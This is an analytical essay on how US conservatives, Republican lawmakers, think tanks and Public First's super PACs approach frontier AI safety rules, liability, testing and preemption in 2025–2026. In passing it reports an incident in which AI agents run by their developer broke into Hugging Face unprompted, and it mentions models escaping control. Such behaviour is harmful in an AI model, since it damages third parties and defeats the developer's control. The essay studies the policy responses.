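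MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes a bill that would make operators liable for knowingly running an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would face criminal and civil liability for failing to build reasonable safeguards if they knew or had reason to know that the agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop violations. Murphy said that the heads of big AI companies would have to develop AI responsibly "or face prison time".

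The bill covers autonomous cyberattacks, one of the dangers in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. But as MeriTalk describes it, the bill applies to agents of any size and to small hacks as well as disasters, so it is closer to general liability law than to a frontier safety rule. Hawley usually relies on liability. He had already worked with Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, on the AI LEAD Act, which would let victims of dangerous AI systems sue as they can over any other product, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*.

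Liability offers limited protection against catastrophe. A company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets, and a lawsuit cannot undo mass casualties. The threat of prison might make executives more careful, but prosecutors would still have to prove what the company knew. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the hearing that criminal law could fall short because hacking statutes often require intent. He recommended strict liability for AI developers, which would make them pay even if they had taken reasonable care. Hawley's two approaches complement each other because the tests in S. 2938 would give a company reason to know what its model could do.

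### Bannon and the May 2026 letter

Bannon has a large audience among Trump's supporters but no vote in Congress. For more than a year before the May 2026 letter, he had warned them mainly about AI's effect on jobs, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He told Axios that the letter "takes us next level" because it called for "mandatory testing and government approval".

Humans First, which calls itself a conservative social movement, organized the letter. Its chair, Amy Kremer, is a longtime activist in the Tea Party, the movement against taxes and government spending that arose during Barack Obama's presidency. The other signatories included Steinhauser, Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies, and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. WCBM's *Trump allies push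 for government testing, approval of 'potentially dangerous' AI systems* counted about three dozen church leaders among the 61 signatories.

The letter reached the press on 18 May, three days before Trump was due to sign his order on voluntary testing. The signatories wanted "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval of potentially dangerous frontier AI systems" before release. They wrote that the most powerful systems can, or soon will, help people design bioweapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. They argued that the government already controls nuclear materials and certifies aircraft, so it should treat these systems with the same care. Gizmodo's *Steve Bannon Petitions Trump to Review New AI Models Before Their Release* quotes a longer list of risks that also includes election integrity and military capabilities.

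The letter is a clear request for a strict frontier safety rule. If the government has to approve a model before release, the company in effect needs a license, as in the framework Mitt Romney published in 2024. S. 2938 doesn't go that far. The letter also shows that concern about catastrophic risk had spread beyond lawmakers who specialize in national security.

The passages that news outlets quoted do not specify which models are "potentially dangerous", who would approve them or what standard they would have to meet. Setting a standard would be harder than in aviation, because engineers largely agree on what makes an aircraft safe and how to test it, but there is no comparable agreement about frontier models. An approval system without a standard could become either a formality or an excuse for officials to favor some companies over others. Susie Wiles raised a similar concern when she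 wrote that Trump was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

Trump did not do what the letter asked. On 2 June he signed an order that asked companies to voluntarily submit models for testing up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

### Bannon and Sanders at the Pro-Human Assembly

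On 15 September 2026, the day after Trump called fears of AI a hoax, Bannon and Bernie Sanders spoke one after the other to nearly 300 people in a Washington ballroom. The Future of Life Institute organized the event, called the Pro-Human Assembly. Other speakers included the Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Chip Roy and the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, Salvatore Cordileone, according to Scripps News' *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground*.

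Sanders and Bannon criticized the industry in similar terms. Sanders said that executives driven by profit were making decisions for everyone. Bannon said that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs" (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). He also accused AI companies of exploiting the crisis to create "a moat, a cartel".

Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon both called for curbs on AI but disagreed about almost everything else. Sanders wanted a law permanently banning superintelligence and a treaty with China to pause advanced AI development. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and AI technology before turning to domestic rules. He also wanted to remove all Chinese nationals from American laboratories, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). "We're not doomers," he told an audience. He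 thought Trump should act by executive order because the matter was too urgent for legislation.

Bannon's preference for an executive order is a weakness in his position. Trump had just dismissed the danger, so he was unlikely to issue one. Even if he did, the next president could revoke it, as Trump had revoked Biden's. Expelling Chinese researchers might protect American secrets, but it would do nothing about an American model that escaped its developer's control.

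Bannon's appearance is better evidence against the partisan charge than of support for any particular bill. He publicly contradicted Trump, whose favor matters to his career, within a day of the "hoax" posts. A skeptic could point out that the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for AI regulation for years, hosted the event and that one of its staff signed the May letter. The institute also organized the Statement on Superintelligence, an October 2025 petition. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) reported that the petition called for a ban on research that could lead to superintelligence and that hundreds of public figures had signed it, including Bannon, Prince Harry and the rapper will.i.am.

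The institute clearly helped to bring Bannon into a broad coalition. But his demands about China and his preference for executive action differed sharply from what Sanders proposed on the same stage, which suggests that he was not repeating shared talking points. The Statement is weaker evidence than the May letter, because a one-time signature on a short petition, among hundreds of people with very different politics, is little indication of which law a conservative signatory would support.

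### Specific rules or hostility to AI

These conservatives differ widely in how specific they are. Hawley has written bills with thresholds, duties and penalties. The May letter calls for a recognizable kind of regulation but leaves its design to others. Allen objects to the whole enterprise, so no safety test could resolve his objection.

At least two groups from the May letter have since become more specific, agreeing on the main features of a frontier law. On 16 September 2026, the Institute for Family Studies and Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI joined consumer and progressive groups in a letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The signatories warned of "catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity" and asked for binding standards written by the government, compulsory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could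 exceed. Most of the other signatories were not conservative.

General hostility to the AI industry also contributes to this support. Axios called Kremer and Steinhauser "anti-AI activists", and the May letter cited threats to children, workers and the American "way of life" as well as to security. Bannon says that AI could be a great technology, and most of his complaints are about who controls it. A frontier safety law would satisfy only some of these concerns. An AI system that never helped a terrorist or escaped its developer's control could still take people's jobs, and Bannon would still oppose the companies behind it.

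People can be hostile to the industry and still support a specific rule. Many who pushed for earlier safety laws disliked the companies that those laws regulated. But hostility affects how long the support lasts. A populist who backs frontier rules mainly to punish technology companies might lose interest in a bill that the companies had come to accept, or might prefer one that hurt the companies more and protected the public less.

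### Blaming the tool

Other conservatives think Hawley blames technology for what people do with it. *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), an article on the conservative website RedState, called his liability plan "a way of blaming the sword for the hand that wields it" and compared it to making car manufacturers pay when robbers use their cars to get away. For example, it argued that hackers in China who had impersonated Trump officials were solely to blame for what they did.

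The comparison works for a criminal who misuses an ordinary tool, but not for the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI was running the agents itself and no outside criminal told them to break in. A closer comparison would be a car with a defect that makes it drive into people, for which the manufacturer can already be liable. RedState also said the plan would make AI companies liable for "any hacking incidents", but the bill Hawley and Murphy announced would require prosecutors to show that the developer had reason to know of the danger and had not taken reasonable precautions.

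RedState also objected that heavy liability would chill American AI development during a race with China. Two Republicans at Hawley's hearing made similar points. Rick Scott of Florida said that the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life" and that the United States had to stay competitive in AI. Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged people's fears but said that the country must not "fall behind China". A third, Ashley Moody of Florida, was more open to new rules and asked witnesses about incident reporting and transparency.

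This objection is stronger against the liability bill than against S. 2938. American courts would find it hard to punish a developer in China, so American companies would bear a legal risk that their Chinese rivals would mostly avoid. They might respond by delaying useful agents or removing features. S. 2938 would require them to disclose some confidential information and spend staff time on compliance, but a company that cooperated with the program could release its model whatever the test results were.

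## Conservative policy writers and think tanks

Hawley and Bannon distrust the AI companies, but most conservative policy analysts distrust regulators at least as much. Analysts who take catastrophic risk seriously therefore have to explain why it justifies a new law. Several have done so in essays and papers more precise than most politicians' statements. They tend to judge frontier bills one at a time, and the best known of them opposed SB 1047 but later proposed a federal rule based partly on SB 53.

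### Dean Ball and the case for disclosure

Dean Ball co-wrote Trump's AI Action Plan in 2025 and then joined the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a technology think tank. Robert Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Ball thinks some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive within 20 years and regards AI-assisted bioweapons research as "a real threat model, obviously". Wiblin nonetheless counts him among the most prominent skeptics of AI regulation. Ball explains his skepticism by saying that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive". Reacting works well when the first accident is small enough to learn from, but whether that would be true of catastrophic risks is disputed.

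Ball welcomed Newsom's veto of SB 1047. The next day, in *What Comes After SB 1047?*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he argued that the bill had tried to do too much. He wrote that the public had debated its liability rules but barely noticed the identity checks on data-center customers or the new auditing industry with its own regulator. He suggested splitting the bill up, and thought that serious work on any one of audits, whistleblower protection or transparency would produce something sensible.

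Ball also warned early on that AI safety could become partisan. Some of the bill's supporters were talking about allying with unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation to pass a much broader law. Encode Justice, a co-sponsor of SB 1047, had already recruited more than 100 members of the actors' union, some of whom, Ball wrote, dismissed the idea of catastrophic risk. He feared that such alliances would turn AI safety into "just another generic left-wing cause", although he saw nothing inherently partisan in the subject and described the movement at the time as pro-science and wary of massive state intervention.

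Ball's next objection to SB 1047 was technical and concerned the trigger of 10^26 training operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (July 2025) that a law should cover large AI developers instead of particular models. Their list of dangers closely resembles the one in SB 53.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering and does better with more computing power for this step. That power doesn't count as training. A smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the training threshold but beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. The computing used in training is also hard to measure. A legislature would have to decide whether to count the computing that generates artificial training data, or a failed run that engineers restart from an earlier point. Two states could decide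 differently, leaving the same model subject to the law in one and exempt in the other. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold also covers more models that are no longer at the frontier.

Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed to cover any company that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing, which they thought would mean five to ten American firms. They compared this to the regulation of banks and insurers, whose products also change faster than statutes. They took no position in the paper on what the companies should have to do. The FRONTIER Act later adopted a spending test for its heavier duties but kept the 10^26 threshold.

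Ball specified developers' duties in a draft federal bill, which he published soon after Newsom signed SB 53 and explained in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*. He thinks the evidence that frontier models can meaningfully help with cyberattacks and synthetic biology justifies modest action, although nobody knows when the harm will come or how extensive it will be. He also thinks officials would probably cause more problems than they solved if they told developers how to reduce the danger. He concluded that the law should require developers to assess and reduce the risks themselves and tell the public how they are doing it.

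Most large developers already write such documents, so the burden would be small. Ball's best argument that a law is still necessary is the example of Safe Superintelligence, a company that spends heavily on research and plans to release nothing until it has built a superintelligence. It has no customers who could demand information or take their business elsewhere.

Companies whose language models have many users would also have to publish a "model specification" describing how they intend a model to behave, any political bias they have built in, and what they change for children. Ball took this idea partly from Trump's 2025 order against "woke AI", which he had helped to draft. The provision shows that a disclosure rule can also serve conservative aims, although David Sacks complains that AI rules covertly advance progressive ones.

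For harm that has already happened, Ball would rely on the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case, under which people can already sue AI companies. He had recently changed his mind about the common law and now thinks it will serve well for at least a few years. SB 53 also creates no new liability rules, which Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* identified as its main difference from SB 1047. In return for the disclosure duties, Ball's proposal would bar states for three years from enacting new laws on AI developers that cover algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, mental health or mandatory disclosure.

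The plan leaves a gap because courts act after the damage and the published documents contain only what a company says about itself. Ball's summary of the bill mentions neither audits nor whistleblower protection, although he had been open to both in 2024. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that "mere transparency is insufficient", and points out that in 2025 several companies reported higher biological risks from their models and several found people using them for cyberattacks. Ball relies on much the same evidence, so the disagreement is over whether officials could do anything useful with it beyond making companies publish documents.

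Few people on either side liked the bargain. Anton Leicht endorsed it in *The Devil You Know* and was encouraged by the response, but found that some safety advocates preferred to wait for the technology-industry right to fail politically. People on the other side asked why they should compromise while they had all the leverage.

### Samuel Hammond and government capacity

Samuel Hammond, FAI's chief economist, claims in *Ninety-five theses on AI* that even in the best case, an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, is likely to cause "state collapse / regime change". Government agencies would be unable to keep up with the society around them. No frontier bill directly addresses this danger. Hammond wants to make the state more capable through deep changes to hiring, procurement and administrative procedure, and thinks Congress will need to pass laws at a pace unknown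 since Franklin Roosevelt's presidency. He also thinks that extra layers of process and oversight slow the government's own use of AI.

This is an unusual position for a think tank on the right, because most conservatives who fear government failure want the government to do less. Hammond's reasoning leads to a stronger state that regulates few things. He is fairly flexible about how to regulate frontier developers. *I Got 95 Theses But a Glitch Ain't One*, a commentary on his list, quotes him accepting compute thresholds "as a temporary measure" for identifying laboratories trying to build general AI. Ball's criticisms of the thresholds mostly concern what happens when they become permanent, so the two men disagree less than they appear to.

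FAI did not support SB 1047. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that opposed the bill, reports in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that FAI complained of "a chillingly vague enforcement regime" around measures it called ostensibly reasonable. This objection concerns how the state would have punished companies, and does not rule out support for a better-drafted law.

### Disagreement at the Heritage Foundation

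Writers at the Heritage Foundation, one of the most influential conservative think tanks, have taken several positions on frontier AI. In June 2024 a research associate there attacked SB 1047. The foundation's *California's Gift to Big Tech* (2024) argues that the bill's reporting duties and new regulator would lead to regulatory capture, and that a model's size does not make it dangerous. The regulatory capture argument is weak against the bill as amended, which would mostly not have applied to start-ups without $100 million to spend on training.

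The article's defense of open models, which anyone may download and modify, is stronger. A developer cannot control what strangers do with a copy. If the developer is liable anyway, it may stop releasing copies, which would hurt the small firms that build on them even if the bill never mentioned those firms. The International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) called the result "a gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier". The letter also found a flaw in the $100 million test. Because computing gets cheaper, a rival could train an equally powerful model six months later for less than $100 million and face no regulation.

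In February 2026 another Heritage writer came close to endorsing a frontier safety rule. Upadhyaya (2026), in *AI*, argued that the economic and military incentives to develop AI are too strong for anyone to stop its development, but that governments can still steer it if they act before systems become too autonomous to control. The argument does not depend on when human-level AI arrives, because systems that plan and act with little supervision already exist. Upadhyaya considers such systems, above a certain level of ability, more like nuclear technology than a smartphone app.

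Upadhyaya wanted the United States and India to agree on that level and then "require rigorous safety testing and red teaming" above it. In red teaming, testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The two governments would also limit the use of such systems in especially sensitive fields and protect open models, without nationalizing AI or freezing its development. The article does not explain who would run the tests or whether a company could release a model that failed. Upadhyaya works on India policy and wrote for a summit in New Delhi, so the article is better evidence of one Heritage fellow's support for compulsory testing than of Heritage's own.

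A longer Heritage paper that June, Swanson and Richards's *Technology and the Human Person* (2026), was more cautious. They wrote that "safety concerns are shared across the political spectrum" and that opinions about AI rarely follow the usual division between left and right. They put effective altruists who want aggressive intervention at one extreme and "accelerationists", who think the benefits far outweigh the risks, at the other. They prefer "balanced, U.S.-sovereign safeguards" that involve neither global bodies nor a pact with China, but they do not specify those safeguards. They warn policymakers against acting first and asking questions later. They also claim that worries about safety "nearly ground AI to a halt during the Biden Administration", which is hard to reconcile with the release of GPT-4 and o1 in those years.

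Heritage's writers have mostly sided with the states, with reservations, on whether federal law should override state laws. In *Federal AI Power Grab Could End State Protections for Kids and Workers* (2025), Daniel Cochrane opposed the ten-year moratorium because it would sideline the states just as AI began to upend society. But he also asked Congress for narrow limits on state bills modeled on California's and Colorado's, which he said "foist doomer AI standards on the rest of the nation". His opposition to the moratorium therefore should not be counted as support for frontier rules.

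Two months later, Hodges and Cochrane (2025) suggested in *A Federalist Approach to AI Policy* that companies could register a model under one state's charter, much as they choose a state in which to incorporate. In their example, if xAI chartered its Grok model in Texas, California could not impose stricter rules on the issues the charter covered. Federal minimum protections would stop states from competing to offer the weakest charter, so the plan's effect on catastrophic risk would depend almost entirely on which protections Congress included. In *Trump's Executive Order on AI Might Be a Bridge Too Far*, Heritage lawyers Jipping and Malcolm later objected to Trump's order against state AI laws, arguing that national policy should respect federalism.

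### The free-market case against frontier rules

Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, rejects most of this. At a House hearing in September 2025, he contrasted a European habit of regulating first with an American philosophy of letting people try things first (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*). He said states were importing the European approach and might make it costlier and more confusing than the original. He argued that European rules are precautionary and highly detailed, so they restrict a technology before anyone has shown that it does harm. On regulatory capture, he quoted a remark that "paperwork favors the powerful".

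R Street would instead regulate what people do with AI. R Street Institute's *California Rejects AI Regulatory Extremism*, written after the SB 1047 veto, argues that the bill treated building powerful systems as risky in itself. It says officials should judge applications by cost-benefit analysis and act on risks they can prove. A coalition letter to Newsom, R Street's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, makes the same point and claims signatories from "across the ideological spectrum". Opponents did not present SB 1047 as a partisan measure when they were trying to persuade a Democratic governor.

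Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute and a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, disputes that superintelligent AI is likely to cause human extinction. His *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* argues against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that calls for stopping the development of superintelligence. He considers that proposal an extreme attempt to outlaw promising progress. He had earlier signed an *Open Letter* asking Newsom to veto SB 1047, along with colleagues and a director at the Competitive Enterprise Institute. The two positions need separate defenses, because someone could think human extinction very unlikely and still worry about the lesser catastrophes that SB 1047 covered.

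Some writers on the right also object to AI oversight by the security agencies, which they distrust. An essay in The Blaze accepted that the cyber danger was real but complained that a federal order on AI moved authority from a standards institute that works in the open to the National Security Agency and the Treasury, which would judge models by secret criteria. Townhall's *Trump Rejects EO on AI* called the order that Trump declined to sign in May 2026 "a Deep State doozy". Anyone who designs a testing agency to suit national-security Republicans will have to address this distrust.

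Some free-market writers are open to frontier AI rules. In *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, the libertarian Reason Foundation approved of SB 53 because the law leaves companies free to experiment and gives the state information about risks as they emerge. In *Congress Has Fresh Chance to Address AI Governance*, the R Street Institute also allowed that Congress could consider model safety and transparency when it overrides state laws.

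### How likely, how knowable, and whose job

The two camps disagree first about how likely the harm is, or at least about how much proof a law requires. Some conservatives who want regulation agree with the skeptics on this. American Affairs' *Beyond Safetyism* (2025) proposes strict rules to protect children from chatbots and would deal with rogue superintelligence later. It argues that politicians cannot act on dangers unlike anything the public has experienced, and that talk of extinction reminds conservatives of climate activists and Covid.

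That was a fair description of the politics in August 2025, but it is less accurate now. By May 2026, after Mythos, Kevin Frazier (2026) was arguing in *The End of the AI Binary* that the division between accelerationists and doomers was collapsing, and that this was overdue. The Hugging Face break-in then provided an example of actual harm. It also exposed a problem with regulating only uses of AI, because such rules might not have covered agents that OpenAI was still testing. Nobody has yet observed an AI-enabled biological attack or a lasting loss of control, so Thierer's demand for proof still has force for those risks.

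Ball also objected that regulating uses can burden far more people. He cited a California rule that requires would-be state contractors to document all their uses of generative AI. R Street's approach is lighter because it wants officials to act only on proven risks, but a legislature that agrees to regulate uses may not accept that limit.

Neither Ball nor Thierer trusts officials to write technical standards for a technology that changes this fast. Thierer concludes that government should wait. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that it should first collect information, because experts still disagree about how to recognize or measure dangerous behavior in a model. They think reducing that uncertainty may be the main task of regulation for now. Their conclusion seems better, because waiting produces knowledge only if someone outside the companies can see what is happening. Upadhyaya's plan is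 the most vulnerable to regulators' lack of knowledge, because two governments must agree on benchmarks before any duty applies.

Conservative think tanks also disagree about whether state AI rules are worse than none. R Street wants Congress to preempt them comprehensively, and Thierer, in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, urged a House working group to consider a pause on new AI rules. The free-market James Madison Institute says the 2025 moratorium would still have let states prosecute fraud and discrimination under laws that apply to every technology. Those laws would not require a company to test whether its model could help someone make bioweapons. Groups that oppose preemption often have different concerns. The Institute for Family Studies' *Mr. President, It’s Time to Put Kids First in AI Policy* opposes it mainly to protect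 children.

Ball concedes that overriding state laws works best where people already agree on the right rules, and that they do not agree on AI. He defends a three-year freeze as time to find out which rules are right. If Congress had enacted the freeze when he proposed it, it would have lasted through the Mythos and Hugging Face episodes. Its ban on new disclosure mandates would probably have blocked the safety-plan requirements that New York and Illinois have since adopted. His federal bill would have replaced most of what those requirements do, but it has no equivalent of Illinois's outside audits.

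## Advocacy groups with Republican founders, and who pays for them

Ball, Thierer and the Heritage writers argue about what a frontier law should contain. Other groups, some led by Republicans, lobby, advertise and spend campaign money to get one passed. Critics on the right call these groups fronts for Democratic donors. Judging that claim requires knowing who the donors are, which is mostly not on record, and what the Republican leaders thought before they had donors, for which there is some evidence.

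### Public First

Chris Stewart, a Republican who represented Utah in the House for more than a decade, and Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, announced Public First in November 2025. They described it as a counterweight to the AI industry's super PACs and hoped to raise $50 million, according to Slashdot's *Two Former US Congressmen Announce Fundraising for Candidates Supporting AI Regulation*. *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, by the blogger danieleth, quotes their press release, in which Stewart asked for "meaningful oversight of the most powerful technology ever created" and Carson wanted to guard against risks to "our children, jobs, national security, and humanity".

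The organization consists of a nonprofit and three super PACs. The nonprofit, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4) that runs polls and policy campaigns. According to Citation Needed's *Public First*, Stewart runs the super PAC Defending Our Values, which works on Republican races, and Carson runs Jobs and Democracy, which backs Democrats. The third super PAC, Public First, is bipartisan.

Super PACs must publicly report their donors, but the nonprofit, a 501(c)(4), does not have to. Elections cannot be a 501(c)(4)'s primary activity, which usually means it must spend less than half its money on them. But it can give money to a super PAC, whose filings then list the nonprofit but not its donors.

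Public First Action wants companies to disclose how they manage the risks of frontier models, and supports export controls on chips and targeted rules on AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. It opposes overriding state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. Carson told CNBC, in *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026), that preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Congress dealt with these problems comprehensively. The group also sends candidates a questionnaire on transparency, national security, whistleblowers, children and the workforce, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026).

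### Stewart's reasons

Stewart, who had served on the House Intelligence Committee, told Deseret News before Utah's June 2026 primaries that nobody understood the importance of beating China in AI better than he did. But he said he had also seen the risks, because the committee had a role in approving Project Maven, which brought AI into military intelligence. He said his aims were privacy, the protection of children, and tests before release to show "what potential threats" a model poses.

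Only the testing is a frontier safety measure, and he did not say whether the law should require it or what should happen to a model that performed badly. He was disappointed that Trump's office had moved to stop the states from regulating AI, but encouraged by executive actions that asked companies for early access to new models. He called regulation "an 80/20 issue", a reference to surveys in which 80 percent of voters wanted guardrails even if they slowed AI down.

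He says even less about catastrophe in his statements for the group. In June he said that protecting children, defending workers and keeping advanced technology from adversaries like China "are not partisan issues". In July he complained that AI executives had spent millions telling Washington that any guardrail was an attack on innovation, and added that "Republicans know better" (Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026)).

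Stewart wanted to regulate technology companies well before Public First existed. In January 2023 he was promoting a bill to bar children under 16 from social media. His earlier record on frontier models is thinner. On 15 October 2025, about six weeks before the launch, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, announced that he would chair its new AI team, which also included Dean Ball. In the announcement, *AFPI Launches Artificial Intelligence Team* (2025), Stewart said the team took inspiration from Trump's AI Action Plan and that America "cannot afford to fall behind". He mentioned families, workers and national security, but not testing or catastrophic risk.

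His change of emphasis in six weeks is less damaging than it first looks, because a press release from a think tank so close to Trump was an unlikely place to call for new duties on AI companies, and he and Carson had probably already begun planning Public First. His account of how the Intelligence Committee changed his mind is weaker evidence in his defense, because he gave it after he had started raising money.

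### Where the money came from

On 12 February 2026 Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the policies it shared with the group "aren't partisan" and would mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less".

Most people assumed the gift would pay for campaign adverts. That spring, Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic had barred the nonprofit from spending it on federal elections. Neither organization had mentioned the restriction until Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Transformer thought the misunderstanding had probably helped Public First, because politicians could believe that a very rich company would defend them if they supported regulation.

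The restriction does less than it appears to, because if Anthropic pays for polling and policy campaigns, the nonprofit can save other donations for elections. Anthropic's gift also increases the nonprofit's total spending, and so the amount it can spend on elections without making them its main activity. Some adverts are also hard to classify. Public First Action ran one that said New Jersey needed leaders like Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, and told viewers to call him about AI safeguards. An advert like that may not count as political activity, because it doesn't tell anyone how to vote.

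Anthropic's employees can give directly to the super PACs. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, gave $1 million to the bipartisan super PAC on 4 May, and five colleagues added more than $2 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026), with dates from Citation Needed. Almost none of this helped Republicans. The bipartisan PAC raised about $3.4 million between April and June and passed $3.3 million to the Democratic PAC, which was spending heavily on Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act. Public First Action sent the Democratic PAC nearly $10 million more in the same period. Stewart's PAC ended June with about $315,000, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

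In June Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*). Its organizers attributed the surge to a backlash against the industry's spending on races like Bores's. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given nothing since February. On 21 July Anthropic announced a second $20 million donation on the same terms, bringing its total to $40 million. By then Anthropic (2026) thought transparency alone was "insufficient" and wanted governments to be able to "slow or block the deployment" of models that posed a serious risk of catastrophe.

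If the June figure is right, donors other than Anthropic had given about $60 million. The public can identify the donors of only the few million dollars of that sum that went directly to the super PACs. Carson told CNBC that the donors included employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X.

Stewart's PAC had raised $8.41 million by 30 September, and about $7.9 million of that, or 94 percent, came from Public First Action, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). Named individuals gave about $161,000, most of it from Jan Leike, a senior Anthropic researcher. Since Anthropic's gifts could not go to elections, nearly all the money for these Republican races came from people whose names and politics are unknown. They may be Democratic donors, as the Bull Moose Project would expect, Republicans, or researchers with no strong party loyalty.

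Michael Cohen, a Berkeley researcher who openly gave $500,000 to one of the PACs, told Transformer that concealing donors this way "seems pretty standard", and the practice is common in Washington. But in Transformer's comparison of the two networks, Leading the Future's super PACs named all their donors, although Leading the Future also funds a nonprofit that does not. Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue but declined to discuss its own donors. It is fair to criticize the group for this, even if all its candidates are sincere.

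### Republican races

Of the first $23.3 million in election spending that Citation Needed counted, $13.2 million went to support Bores in a New York primary. About three-quarters of the rest went to Republican races, so the spending outside that primary was mainly meant to influence which Republicans sat in Congress.

Its Republican adverts began in February 2026. Public First Action praised Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee for backing a child-safety bill and a bill to write Trump's call for a national AI framework into law. Stewart's PAC supported Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who wants to keep AI chips from foreign adversaries. Axios' account of these adverts does not mention catastrophic risk, although Blackburn has proposed duties on it.

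In Texas, Defending Our Values had spent almost $480,000 on Carlos De La Cruz and about $234,000 on Alexandra Mealer by the March primary. According to the Texas Tribune, De La Cruz's website favored AI and crypto development, but also export controls and better security at AI laboratories, which bears on catastrophic risk because thieves could steal a dangerous model. The Tribune reported that Mealer wanted uniform national regulation and offered to help turn Trump's framework, which urged Congress to override burdensome state AI laws, into law. On whether federal law should override state AI laws, she was closer to Leading the Future than to Defending Our Values, which was paying for her adverts.

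Most AI super PAC adverts in Texas did not mention AI. The Tribune's main example came from the other side, an advert by Leading the Future's Republican arm that called Chris Gober, a lawyer running for Congress, a "MAGA warrior". In the blog post quoted earlier, danieleth explains that sponsors talk about whatever voters already care about because the adverts are really meant to show politicians that their position on AI can bring them help or trouble. Winning with these adverts therefore does not show that the district's voters wanted frontier safety rules.

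In Utah's 3rd District, Stewart's PAC spent almost $1 million supporting Representative Celeste Maloy, including nearly $880,000 in a single week. Maloy had been Stewart's chief legal counsel before she ran for the seat he gave up in 2023. Stewart said his group had interviewed her like any other candidate. Her opponent, Phil Lyman, portrayed the support as proof of Anthropic's influence. He told Deseret News, "You don't need to coordinate with someone to know they're buying your steak dinner."

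Maloy acted as a go-between for Utah lawmakers and the White House after the administration quashed a state proposal to make developers disclose risks. She has also introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. This record makes her a better example of a Republican concerned with catastrophic risk than Mealer or Ricketts, though her friendship with Stewart may explain the size of the spending.

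The largest Republican effort was the $15 million project that Public First Action announced in July. It opened with more than $7 million of ads for Senators Josh Hawley of Missouri, Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Ashley Moody of Florida, and for Representative Byron Donalds, who was running for governor of Florida. The group planned to add a dozen Republicans who had backed tighter controls on semiconductors or other sensitive technology, and to praise members who had kept preemption of state AI laws out of the annual defense bill. Some of the money would go to polls of conservatives.

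The adverts for Hawley were a reward for positions he had already taken. He fought the moratorium on state AI laws in the summer of 2025 and introduced his evaluation bill that September, two months before Public First existed. Axios described the project as support for Republicans in the midterms, but Hawley does not face voters again until 2030.

Byron Donalds had support from both networks. In February Leading the Future was putting $5 million toward his campaign, and it eventually spent more than $2 million on adverts for him. He later came out in favor of state AI regulations that Leading the Future's funders opposed, according to NDTV Profit, and in November he won the governorship. Adverts from either network were therefore a poor guide to his views. His later position also suggests that a candidate can benefit from an AI group's spending and still oppose what its funders want, which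 weakens the assumption that Public First buys the support of the Republicans it backs.

### What the spending achieved

By 9 July 2026, according to CNBC, every candidate that Public First's PACs had supported except Bores had won, including Maloy and the two Texans. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026) found that by late October the two AI networks had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general elections. Primaries were a cheaper way to gain influence, particularly in safe districts, where the primary usually decides who goes to Congress.

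Public First did less well in the general election, in which Democrats won both chambers. It spent more than $63 million on the midterms by its own count, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won, according to NDTV Profit. The winners included two Democrats who had written major state AI bills, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado.

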